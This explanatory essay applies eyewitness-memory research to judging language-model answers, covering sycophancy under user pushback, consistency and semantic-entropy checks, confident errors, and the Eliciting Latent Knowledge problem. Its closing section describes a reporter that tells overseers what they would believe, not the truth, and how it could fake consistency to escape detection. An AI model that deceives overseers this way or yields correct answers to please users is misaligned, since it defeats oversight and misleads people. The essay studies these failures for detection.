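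Much older models were often misled even about everyday facts. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, put invented texts into the context window, including one that claimed water is highly toxic. Without these texts, the ChatGPT of the time answered more than 95 percent of the questions correctly. With them, its accuracy fell to 32.9 percent on direct questions such as "Is water poisonous?", 47.1 percent on questions one step removed, such as whether thirsty people want to drink water, and 53.3 percent on more distant ones, such as whether life began in water.

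All three models in the experiment also became steadily less accurate as the style of the false claim's source changed from a Twitter post to a blog, then a news report, then a research paper. Bian and colleagues compare this to people's deference to authority. But a research paper can also describe mechanisms and measurements that a Twitter post has no room for, so the models may have responded to the extra detail. Attributing the same sentence to each source would separate the effect of authority from the effect of detail.

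More basically, it is unclear what these answers mean, because people often ask a model about a text they have given it and usually want answers that follow the text. A model that reads an article about toxic water and then calls water poisonous may be treating the article as the premise of an exercise. The volunteers who marked the answers counted this as an error because they judged answers against the real world. Telling the model to answer from general knowledge, even where the text disagrees, would make the test fairer.

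### "Are you sure?"

Challenging an answer adds little or no factual information to the conversation, but it signals that the user is dissatisfied. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed their answers to suit the challenge in 58 percent of cases. Three-quarters of these changes were from wrong to right, but the models gave up a correct answer in about 15 percent of all cases. Challenges that cited a source were the most likely to cause this, much as the research-paper style did the most damage in 2023.

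Rates like these depend heavily on the test. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6 percent of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 percent for an earlier model. The same model accepted 29 percent of the false theorems. Flattering a user's business plan and failing to spot a faulty theorem are different failures, so a low rate of one is weak evidence about the rate of the other. To find out how easily a particular model changes its answers about birth years, an interviewer has to test it on birth years, preferably with the version in use, since developers keep changing how their models respond to disagreement.

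A model may change its answer after a challenge for at least three reasons. It may have found a mistake on a second attempt, it may be agreeing with the user, or random sampling may have produced a different year, as it sometimes would without any challenge. Only the first suggests better access to what the model has stored.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Berberette and colleagues suggested in 2024 that sycophancy comes partly from training on human feedback, because people like having their beliefs confirmed and reward answers that confirm them.

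In the usual version of this training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The scores have to predict the choices:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal result of this training is

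$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{new}}(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose a user insists that the botanist was born in 1871. One answer agrees, and the other politely says 1874. The raters can't check the year, and 60 percent of them prefer the answer that agrees. If the model agreed one time in five before training, the odds of agreement were 1 to 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies these odds by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. After training, the model agrees more than 90 percent of the time, although the raters' preference was mild.

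Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, and raters who look up the year would push the model the other way. But the example shows that a model can become sycophantic if raters lean slightly towards agreement on questions where they can't tell who is right, even if they don't want flattery. An interviewer most needs an independent answer on those same questions.

Some evidence links the training to the behaviour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Bian and colleagues also found that, from an early instruction-following version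 to ChatGPT, OpenAI's models became easier to sway with opinions. This is weaker evidence, because the later models differed in other ways and following a supplied text closely is partly a skill.

Approval-seeking can't be the whole explanation, because a claim in the context window can change a model's answer even when no user seems to want it changed. This resembles a witness trusting another person's memory, whereas sycophancy is closer to a witness avoiding an awkward disagreement.

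### Starting again with a clean window

The dispute between Loftus and McCloskey was hard to settle because nobody can undo a suggestion and question the same witness again. Experimenters have to compare groups and infer what the misled group would have remembered without it. In an ordinary chat, a suggestion doesn't change a language model's weights, so the interviewer can open a new conversation and get the answer the model would have given without the suggestion.

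Dutta, Patil and Bajaj recovered most of Llama 3.2 3B's correct answers in much this way, by removing the argument from its context window. But clearing the window removes only what the conversation added. If the model learned a misprinted birth year in training, it will give the same wrong year in a new conversation.

The modified test is useful here too. Suppose the user has insisted on 1871 and the model has given in. The interviewer can ask the model, in the same conversation, to choose between 1874, the correct year, and 1878. If it chooses 1874 as often as it does in a new conversation, the correct year still influences its answer even with the suggestion in the context window. As with the hammer and the wrench, correct guesses will hide part of any loss, so the interviewer needs many such questions.

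The contrast with witnesses is weaker when a chatbot has memory or web search. A chatbot with memory saves notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations. If one note reads "user is researching a botanist born in 1871", a new conversation begins with the suggestion already in place. The weights are still unchanged, so the interviewer can solve this by deleting the notes or switching the feature off. Web search causes the same problem whenever it returns a page that misprints the botanist's birth year.

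Further training is more serious because it changes the weights. Bian and colleagues compared the two routes in Alpaca, a small open model, using the same false statements. They trained the model on up to 1,846 invented texts about 20 statements, or roughly 92 per statement. They either adjusted all the weights or used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

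| How Alpaca received the false statements | Direct questions | One step removed | More distant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 83.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Training all weights, 1,846 texts | 73.3 | 69.2 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| LoRA, 80 texts | 66.7 | 65.8 | 59.6 | 64.0 |
| LoRA, 1,846 texts | 60.0 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| One text in the context window | 32.9 | 40.0 | 45.4 | 39.4 |

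A single text in the context window reduced accuracy more than dozens of texts in training did, but the effect of training would persist into the next conversation. The text in the window reduced accuracy most on direct questions, as expected of a specific suggestion. Training all the weights reduced it most on distant questions, which suggests that some of the loss came from a general decline in ability rather than from accepting the false claims. Training on an equal number of true texts would show how much of the loss was due to that decline.

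Unlike a witness, a model can be restored to its earlier state after training, provided someone kept a copy. Someone running an open model can load the old weights, or remove the weights that LoRA added, and ask again. Someone using a company's chatbot depends on the company to keep the earlier version available.

### Asking without supplying the answer

The cognitive interview puts open questions before specific ones so that witnesses describe the event before the interviewer's wording can influence them. If each question to a model is asked in a separate conversation, the order doesn't affect the model, but starting with open questions still helps the interviewer. An open question such as "What can you tell me about this botanist?" shows which subjects the model raises unprompted, and the interviewer can then ask about those subjects without building guessed details into the questions.

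For the same reason, the interviewer should keep the model's own answers out of later questions. If the model's open account says a botanist was born in 1871, the interviewer should next ask "Where was she born?" rather than "You said she was born in 1871, so where?", which presents a possible confabulation as an established fact. To check for less obvious hints, the interviewer can ask the same question about an invented botanist. If the model gives the same answer, it probably comes from the wording of the question.

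An interviewer can test the effect of suggestion by copying a design from LaPaglia and Chan. In their study, a robber fired three warning shots. Some people then read that he fired "two warning shots", while others read an otherwise identical sentence that said only "warning shots". Each detail in the study was misleading for some people and neutral for others. For the botanist, the interviewer would ask the model one question that mentions her birth in 1871 and the same question without the year, each in a new conversation. The difference between the answers measures the effect of mentioning the year.

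Challenges also need a control. After a random half of the answers, the interviewer asks "Are you sure?" After the rest, the interviewer makes a neutral request, such as "Please answer the question once more." Both versions use the same temperature and instruction about guessing. Even a neutral request may suggest that the first answer was wrong, so it is worth also asking the question in a new conversation that doesn't include the first exchange.

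The table shows what the control could reveal, again starting with 140 stored answers and 60 confabulated ones. The survival rates are invented, and for simplicity each row applies one follow-up to all 200 answers.

| Follow-up | Stored answers that survive | Confabulated answers that survive | Diagnostic ratio | Share of survivors that are stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral repetition | 133 | 42 | 1.36 | 76% |
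| "Are you sure?" | 98 | 30 | 1.40 | 77% |

In this example, neutrally repeating the question separates stored answers from confabulated ones almost as well as challenging the model does, and it keeps 35 stored answers that the model would have abandoned under pressure. An interviewer who tried only the challenge would see that stored answers held up better than confabulated ones and might conclude that the pressure was needed to tell them apart.

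## Whether consistent answers are accurate answers

Once an interviewer has ruled out suggestion and kept the instructions about guessing fixed, the obvious test is to ask again and see whether the answer stays the same. Most people trust this test. According to *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, police officers, lawyers and mock jurors all take inconsistent statements as a sign that a witness is generally inaccurate. Applied to a language model, the reasoning has four steps:

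1. A model that has stored a fact gives the same answer each time.
2. A model that is confabulating gives answers that vary.
3. So an answer that stays the same is probably stored.
4. Most stored answers are true, so it is probably true as well.

Steps 1 and 2 are only tendencies, so step 3 is not certain, and its strength depends on the diagnostic ratio. Step 4 depends on the training text, and it fails for the botanist whose only biography misprints her birth year. Witnesses are a good first test of the argument because experimenters can check each repeated detail against a film.

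### Contradicted, dropped and new details

American judges routinely tell juries to consider whether a witness's statements conflict. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009), in *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, call the belief behind this instruction the Courtroom Theory of memory. They compared its predictions with the results of 19 experiments in which people saw a filmed crime or a live event and, in most cases, described it twice. One of the largest, by Gilbert and Fisher (2006), had 192 witnesses.

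In *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) did the same with two cognitive interviews. They showed 80 students and university staff a two-minute film of a man following a woman home. Some had interviews soon after the film and two days later, some soon after and seven days later, and the rest seven and nine days later. In both interviews, the interviewers used context reinstatement and the "report everything" instruction, and told witnesses not to guess.

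The table gives the percentage of details that were correct, grouped by what happened to them between the two interviews. The figures for the second experiment come from its average counts.

| What the witness did with the detail | Example | Gilbert and Fisher | Odinot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it both times | White man, both times | 95 | 88 |
| Gave it first, then left it out | Baseball cap | 93 | 71 |
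| Gave it only the second time | Red shirt | 87 | 71 |
| Contradicted it | Clean-shaven, then bearded | 49 | Too rare to measure |

Gilbert and Fisher found that contradicted details were wrong about half the time, as the Courtroom Theory predicts. But if a witness says a robber was clean-shaven and later says he was bearded, at most one of those statements can be right. If Gilbert and Fisher counted both statements, accuracy could not exceed 50 percent. A rate close to that limit would mean that one of the two statements was right nearly every time, so a juror who ignored both would usually be ignoring a true detail.

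Almost all of Gilbert and Fisher's witnesses (189 of 192) recalled at least two new details in a later interview. They added about ten when the questions changed between interviews and about six when the questions stayed the same, which fits the idea that different cues bring back different memories. Lawyers are especially suspicious of such details because memory is supposed to fade. Across the studies that Fisher and colleagues review, the accuracy of these details ranged from 66 to 87 percent. CREST, a British centre for security research, advises interviewers to identify the type of inconsistency, because only some types are linked to memory errors.

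In the Odinot experiment, a second interview added useful information with little loss of accuracy. Witnesses gave an average of 63 correct details and 12 wrong ones in the first interview, then added 15 new correct details and 6 new wrong ones in the second. Accuracy was 84 percent for the first interview and 81 percent for the two combined.

The same counts show how well repetition separates true details from false ones, which can't be calculated from the usual studies of the cognitive interview. Witnesses repeated 81 percent of the correct details from their first interview (51.4 of 63.4) and 60 percent of the errors (7.2 of 12.1). The ratio of these two rates is 1.36, and it lies between 1.33 and 1.42 for all three interview schedules. The odds that a detail from the first interview was correct were about 5 to 1. They rose to about 7 to 1 if the witness repeated the detail and fell to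 about 2.4 to 1 if the witness dropped it, so most of the dropped details were still true. The errors include misremembered colours as well as inventions, and the ratio for inventions alone might be different.

### One mistake and the rest of the testimony

The Courtroom Theory also predicts that a witness who contradicts one of their own statements is unreliable about everything else. The evidence is mostly against this. Fisher and colleagues report correlations of between 0 and 0.35 between the share of contradictions in a witness's testimony and its overall accuracy. They also compared the least consistent witnesses, who had 12 to 18 inconsistencies, with the most consistent, who had at most six. The details that stayed the same were 94 percent correct in one group and 96 percent in the other. Odinot and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between consistency and accuracy, which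 could easily be due to chance.

Fisher and colleagues explain this by proposing that people process the parts of an event fairly independently, so a witness who remembers the robber's face poorly may still remember the getaway car well. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), neither consistency nor accuracy on one aspect of a bank robbery predicted accuracy on the others. The number of contradictions did help somewhat to predict a witness's overall accuracy, so there seems to be a weak link between consistency and accuracy. The link may be stronger for simpler material. When students recalled pictures or objects instead of a crime, those with more inconsistencies were also less accurate about the items they recalled both times.

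An interviewer should therefore also judge a model's answers one at a time. If the model gives two different birth years for the botanist, that is good evidence that at least one of them is wrong, but much weaker evidence that it has named the wrong university for her.

More consistent answers can be less accurate. In one experiment that Fisher and colleagues describe, witnesses tested within half an hour of an event were more accurate but less consistent than witnesses tested two weeks later. Similarly, lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent without adding knowledge.

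### Comparing a model's answers with each other

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies the argument directly to models. It takes a text that a model has written, has the model respond to the same prompt several more times, and checks each sentence of the original against the new responses. The intuition, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model is more consistent when it has the relevant knowledge. If the first biography of the botanist says that she studied in Cardiff and the others name five different cities, the method flags that sentence.

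*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists several ways to compare answers: measuring how similar their wording is, checking whether each version gives the same answers to questions about the text, and using programs to detect contradictions between statements. In the tests by Yehuda and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT did clearly better than chance, but the models tested are now long out of date.

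Semantic entropy gives the disagreement a number. The software collects $N$ answers to one question and groups those that mean the same, so that "1871" and "She was born in 1871" count as one answer. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the answers, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers ten times, giving 1871 six times, 1874 three times and 1868 once. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

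The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Ten different years would give 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. The calculation uses only the sizes of the groups, so the score would be 0.90 whichever of the three years was right.

If all ten of the model's answers are 1871, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. This is the lowest possible score, and it is the same whether she was born in 1871 or 1874.

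Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2024. Semantic entropy worked on kinds of question it had not been tuned for, but they offered it only as a way to detect wrong answers that vary when the question is repeated. The number of errors it misses depends on how many wrong answers stay the same every time.

### Semantic entropy on newer models

Newer models can be consistent on most of the questions they get wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and several alternatives on GPT-5.4 and three other models, using seven sets of questions and usually ten answers per question at temperature 1. For 39 to 99 percent of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the set, all its answers were grouped as having the same meaning, so their semantic entropy was zero.

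The table gives results for GPT-5.4. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The middle column uses the same answers but measures their degree of similarity instead of sorting them into groups. The last column measures how much the model's average token probability changes from one answer to the next, regardless of what the answers mean.

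| Questions | Semantic entropy | Degrees of similarity | Changes in token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous trivia | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Invented financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

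Semantic entropy was at or near chance on four of the seven sets. But I would not blame the model's consistency for all of this. (The set on regulatory filings had only 30 questions, and on every set the best method's margin over at least one rival could be chance.)

Part of the problem is how the software grouped the answers. It turned each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers whose lists were close enough, so two answers that differ by a single digit can end up together. One question in the finance set had the answer "December 15, 2022", and the model's wrong answer differed only in the year. On the cheques and the invented financial texts, scoring how similar the same answers were, instead of grouping them, worked much better, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping missed. But for GPT-4.1-mini, the similarity score was slightly worse than chance on the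 financial texts. For a question about a birth year, comparing the years directly would avoid the problem.

Token probabilities did better on most of the sets, but they also fail to flag some wrong answers. Among wrong answers that all fell into one group, 21 to 56 percent had less token uncertainty than the typical right answer.

Ambiguous trivia questions are a problem for step 1, the claim that stored facts give stable answers. A model can correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15 when asked how many people sit on a criminal jury, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. High entropy in the answers may mean only that the question was vague, so an interviewer should make the question more specific before concluding anything about the model.

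### Invented references

Besides repeating a question, an interviewer can look for disagreement by asking a follow-up question about a different part of the same answer. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had models list papers on a topic, some of which turned out not to exist. For each title, they then asked the model several times who had written the paper.

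The title of a real, well-known paper appears next to its authors' names in many texts, so a model should keep giving the same names, but no text links a title the model invented to anyone. Agrawal and colleagues found that models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent lists of authors for invented papers and often recalled who wrote real ones.

The researchers also asked the model directly whether each paper existed. Asking who wrote the paper has an advantage over this, because the question doesn't suggest an answer that the model could simply confirm.

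The test can make a real reference look invented if the model has stored an obscure paper's title but not its authors. It can also make an invented reference look real if a made-up title in a small field always brings up the field's best-known researcher. Comparing the names with those in the original reference helps with neither problem, because the same researcher would probably appear there too.

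### Cross-examination by a second model

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) automated a longer form of questioning, using one model to test another's claim through a series of questions and follow-ups. The examining model checks whether the answers conflict with the claim or with each other, then judges whether the claim is true. Cohen and colleagues reported that this caught factual errors better than the simpler methods they compared it with.

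A good examiner can find conflicts that repeating the same question would not reveal. If a model says that a botanist was born in 1871, the examiner might ask when she died and at what age. If the model says she died in 1940 at 66, at least one answer is wrong, because a woman born in 1871 would have been 68 or 69. The last two answers imply that she was born in 1873 or 1874, but the mistake could equally be in her age or the year of her death.

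Each question needs a fresh context window. If the questions share one, the model may work out the age from 1871 and produce a life story that is coherent but false.

An examiner can also cause the contradictions it finds. Fisher and colleagues quote a manual that tells trial lawyers to exploit an inconsistency if there is a true one "or if you can manufacture one". An examiner model's questions therefore need the same controls for suggestion as a human interviewer's.

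### Logical checks when nobody knows the answer

An interviewer can notice the conflict over the botanist's age without looking up her birth certificate. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used the same idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, for cases where people can't judge whether an answer is right but can say how several answers must fit together. They found that a chess program far stronger than any human gave very different ratings to positions that were equivalent under the rules. They also found that GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse over time, which a record can't do.

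*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how inconsistent a set of forecasts is by how much money a trader could make from it without taking any risk. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance that a bridge will open this year and a 70 percent chance that it won't. At those odds, a ticket that pays a dollar if the bridge opens is worth 40 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't is worth 70 cents. A trader who sold both tickets at those prices would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, earning ten cents whether or not the bridge opened.

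Passing such a check is much less informative than failing it. A model that gives a bridge a 90 percent chance of opening and a 10 percent chance of not opening is consistent, even if the builders abandoned the bridge years ago. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. But they compared forecasters with each other, and a more capable one may do better at both, so the result doesn't show that a model's consistent forecasts are more accurate than its inconsistent ones.

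Failing to answer a reversed question doesn't count as a contradiction here, because only answers that can't all be true do.

### Errors that survive a change of prompt

The number of stable errors depends greatly on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models, the newest of them from the Llama 3 family, on multiple-choice questions. They reworded the questions, or shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt. They counted a model as consistent on a question if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80 percent chance of getting the same answer.

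Two versions of Llama 3 8B made the same mistake when choosing a drug for a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, the version without instruction training switched between drugs, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again in a different way would have revealed the mistake only in the version that switched.

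Most of the errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, stayed the same, while many more changed on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. This makes sense if the misconceptions come from the training text, where many people repeat them, while the medical errors are more often guesses. A level of consistency that justifies trusting answers on one subject may therefore not justify trusting them on another.

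Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detection methods pick up consistency and not correctness, but their results support a weaker claim. They tested four methods, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, on three sets of questions. The scores differed reliably between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and question set, and between right and wrong answers in six, none of which involved TruthfulQA. On the other two sets, the SelfCheckGPT-based method did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so consistency carries some information about truth where the errors are not popular beliefs.

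### Wrong, certain and in possession of the answer

A stable error might just be a falsehood that the model has stored. That would undermine step 4 but not step 2, the claim that confabulated answers vary. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on questions the model had already answered correctly. A stored falsehood can't explain those errors.

The researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then asked the same questions in two other settings. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students are preparing for a test. Some of the answers were now wrong. For these, the researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability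 and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy.

Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors scored above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so filtering out uncertain answers did not remove them. A filter based on the variety of sampled answers let the most errors through. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) likewise warns that consistency methods in general may miss a fabrication that appears in every sample.

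These errors are the most serious evidence against the argument from consistency, because the model had the right answer available but gave a wrong one, and would have given much the same wrong answer if asked again.

One objection is that the text about Alice and Bob encouraged mistakes. It describes Alice as the smarter of the two, says that both only need to pass, and has the model answer as Bob, so a model that gives a plausible wrong answer may be playing Bob well. The objection is much weaker for the child's message, which gives the model no such role. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 prompts that were more natural and still found that 9 to 43 percent of such errors were highly certain. Measured by semantic entropy alone, the range was 15 to 31 percent for the instruction-tuned models.

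Another objection is that some confident errors are guaranteed, since no threshold separates two overlapping groups perfectly. That is true, and right answers were still more certain than wrong ones overall. But the confident errors fell on the same questions in different settings several times more often than chance would predict, which should not happen if they were only the tail of a random spread.

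The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem, because the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 made its errors with at least as much certainty as the 9-billion one. Post-training may make the problem worse. About a fifth of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the basic Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Results from Pawar and colleagues suggest that newer models also repeat many of their errors, although that experiment did not check whether the models could have given the right answers.

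### Ten questions or one question ten times

Varied questioning is probably better than repetition at exposing the confident errors. Asking again within the child's message would mostly produce the same mistake. By design, every one of these errors disappears when the interviewer drops the child's message and asks the plain question.

Information theory makes the difference exact. Let $A$ be the model's answer and $W$ the wording of the question, chosen at random from a list. The total entropy of the answers splits into two parts:

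$$H(A) = H(A \mid W) + I(A; W)$$

The first part, $H(A \mid W)$, is the average variation when the wording stays the same. The second, $I(A; W)$, is the variation that comes from changing the wording. Repeating a question in one wording can measure only the first. If one wording always gets "1871" and another always gets "1874", repeating either one gives an entropy of 0, but pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

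More variation in a model's answers is useful only if it comes mainly from confabulated ones, but rewording a question also changes answers that the model has stored. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, the models that Ganesh and colleagues tested were right about 25 to 30 percent of the time, but consistently right only 15 to 20 percent of the time. Some of the answers that were right but inconsistent must have been lucky guesses, which an interviewer would want to exclude. Others may have been facts that the model could recall only under some of the prompts.

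A brief search found no experiment that compared varied questions with the same number of plain repetitions. Kim and colleagues used about ten variants of each question but did not compare them with ten repetitions of the original. In the Ganesh experiment, the models always chose the option they rated most probable, so repeating a question exactly could never have changed an answer. Shuffling the options on Med-HALT changed between 31 and 61 percent of the answers from the largest model in each family. Variation clearly revealed more inconsistency than repetition would have, but the experiment did not test repetition on models whose answers vary randomly.

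Extra repetitions may soon stop helping. Pawar and colleagues varied the number of answers from 3 to 20 and got the best average results with ten, although the best number differed between sets of questions. An interviewer who can ask 20 questions might do better to use new wordings for the second ten.

Another option is to question a different model as well. *Large Language Models Hallucination* describes methods that combine repeated answers from one model with a comparison between models. Simhi and colleagues report that even when two models knew the same facts, they made errors on largely different questions, with an overlap of 9 to 16 percent. However, the calculation, as their paper describes it, also counts questions that neither model got wrong, which would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

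A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of questions about stored facts and invented botanists, under the same settings. Researchers would then adjust each method until it kept, say, 90 percent of the stored answers, and count how many confabulations each one detected. Web search would have to be off. Ganesh and colleagues found that rewording a question can change which documents a search returns, so the answers may vary for reasons unrelated to the model's memory.

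Until someone runs that experiment, an interviewer who can ask ten questions could use five wordings twice each, in separate conversations. If the model gives two different birth years for the botanist in response to the same wording, it is probably guessing. If it answers 1871 both times to one wording and 1874 both times to another, at least one of those consistent answers is wrong, and asking either question ten times might not have revealed the error.

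## Knowledge a model has but does not report

Asking a question in several wordings exposes an error only if the answers differ, and a witness who is hiding something has a reason to give the same false answer every time. Better cues may help a mistaken witness who is trying to tell the truth, but a witness who is hiding something already remembers it. The interviewer then needs a way to recognise the lie, or a question that the witness hasn't prepared for.

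The cognitive interview is for cooperative witnesses, but a language model can either fail to recall a fact or withhold it. It may give 1871 as the botanist's birth year because it can't recall the year, or because training or a hidden instruction leads it to give a year other than the one it has stored.

### Interviews for catching liars

People are poor at spotting lies. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* cites an analysis of 206 studies in which more than 20,000 judges told truth from lies correctly only 54 percent of the time. Trained experts also did poorly, partly because they relied on non-verbal signs. People's words are a somewhat better guide. A second analysis found that liars' statements were less consistent, less coherent and less detailed than honest ones.

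Researchers have tried to widen these differences by making lying harder, for example by asking unexpected questions. Someone who falsely claims to have eaten at a restaurant may have prepared an answer about the food but not about where the other diners sat. An honest customer can try to remember, but the liar has to invent an answer on the spot. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* describes several experiments that support this. In one, liars gave fewer visual and spatial details once the questions became unexpected. In another, about travel plans, liars and truth-tellers differed only on the unexpected questions.

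Interviewers also use reverse order to detect lies, which is a different purpose from the one it has in the cognitive interview. A liar already has to invent a story and keep track of it, so telling it backwards should overload a liar sooner than an honest person. In *To freeze or not to freeze*, for example, interviewers took people backwards through an account of a computer game and asked for specific details at each stage.

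The evidence for this is mixed. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* reports the finding in its title and adds that the success of unexpected questions depends on which questions the interviewer asks. It also cites a study in which people took longer to lie than to tell the truth. This supports the idea that lying takes more effort, but the study used only yes-or-no answers.

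Asking for an account in reverse order can also make honest witnesses less accurate. When Dando and Ormerod had honest witnesses describe a robbery backwards, the witnesses gave fewer correct details and more confabulated ones. Interviewers expect short accounts with false details from liars too, so the method can distinguish liars from honest witnesses only if it harms liars' accounts more.

The argument that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth applies poorly to language models. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether a statement is true or false, and reasoning before it answers makes it easy to tell a story in reverse order. Unexpected questions are more promising, because a model in a fresh context window can't see its earlier lies to keep its answers consistent. But its answers can still match if its weights or a hidden instruction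 produce the same lie each time.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the general problem of getting a model to report information that it holds internally but doesn't state. The paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary building built to protect a diamond.

The building has so many sensors and machines that no person can operate it, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible series of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people like best.

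Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor must have represented the screen in some form to predict the footage correctly. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond was really there, they could reject the plan.

The obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. People can mark its answers only in cases they understand, such as clumsy thefts in full view of the camera. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases:

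- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

When a screen hides the theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Training might produce either one, but it favours the simulator if the people marking the answers ever make mistakes, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

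The same thing could happen with the botanist. Suppose the training text includes the biography that misprints her birth year as 1871, but also a census return and a school register that together imply 1874. A model that works like the human simulator answers 1871, as most readers of the biography would. It gives the same answer however the interviewer rewords the question, when the question is asked in reverse, and in whatever role the interviewer assigns it.

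### How a simulator can pass consistency checks

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters whose answers about different cases are inconsistent. Suppose two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but the tampering is obvious on camera in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a human viewer.

In their numerical example, a thief will take the diamond unless the building stops him. Normally, the building has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. But one harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing a certain location in computer memory, is the first step in corrupting the camera. After this action, the predictor's estimate of the chance of tampering rises to 49 percent. People still estimate that chance at 1 percent because they don't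 understand what the action does.

The camera therefore shows a safe diamond about half the time after this action. The human simulator has to explain this footage in a way people would accept. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator attributes half of these cases to each. It almost never reports both, because either one would explain the footage.

| After the harmless-looking action | Direct translator | Human simulator |
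|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | Under 1% |

The translator treats the two events as unrelated, while the simulator reports them together far less often than would happen by chance. Trainers could look for this pattern and penalise it.

A more careful simulator could avoid the penalty. It would start with the human viewer's beliefs, search for suspicious patterns of this kind, and adjust its answers until the patterns disappeared, without changing anything visible on camera. To choose the right adjustments, it would need to know where people's beliefs go wrong. A model only somewhat better than people's own might be enough for this, and it could be much smaller than the full predictor. In one illustration, the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human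 model, while the slightly better model is only twice the size of the human model. Faking consistency could then take far less computation than translating the predictor honestly, so training that rewards efficiency would favour the simulator.

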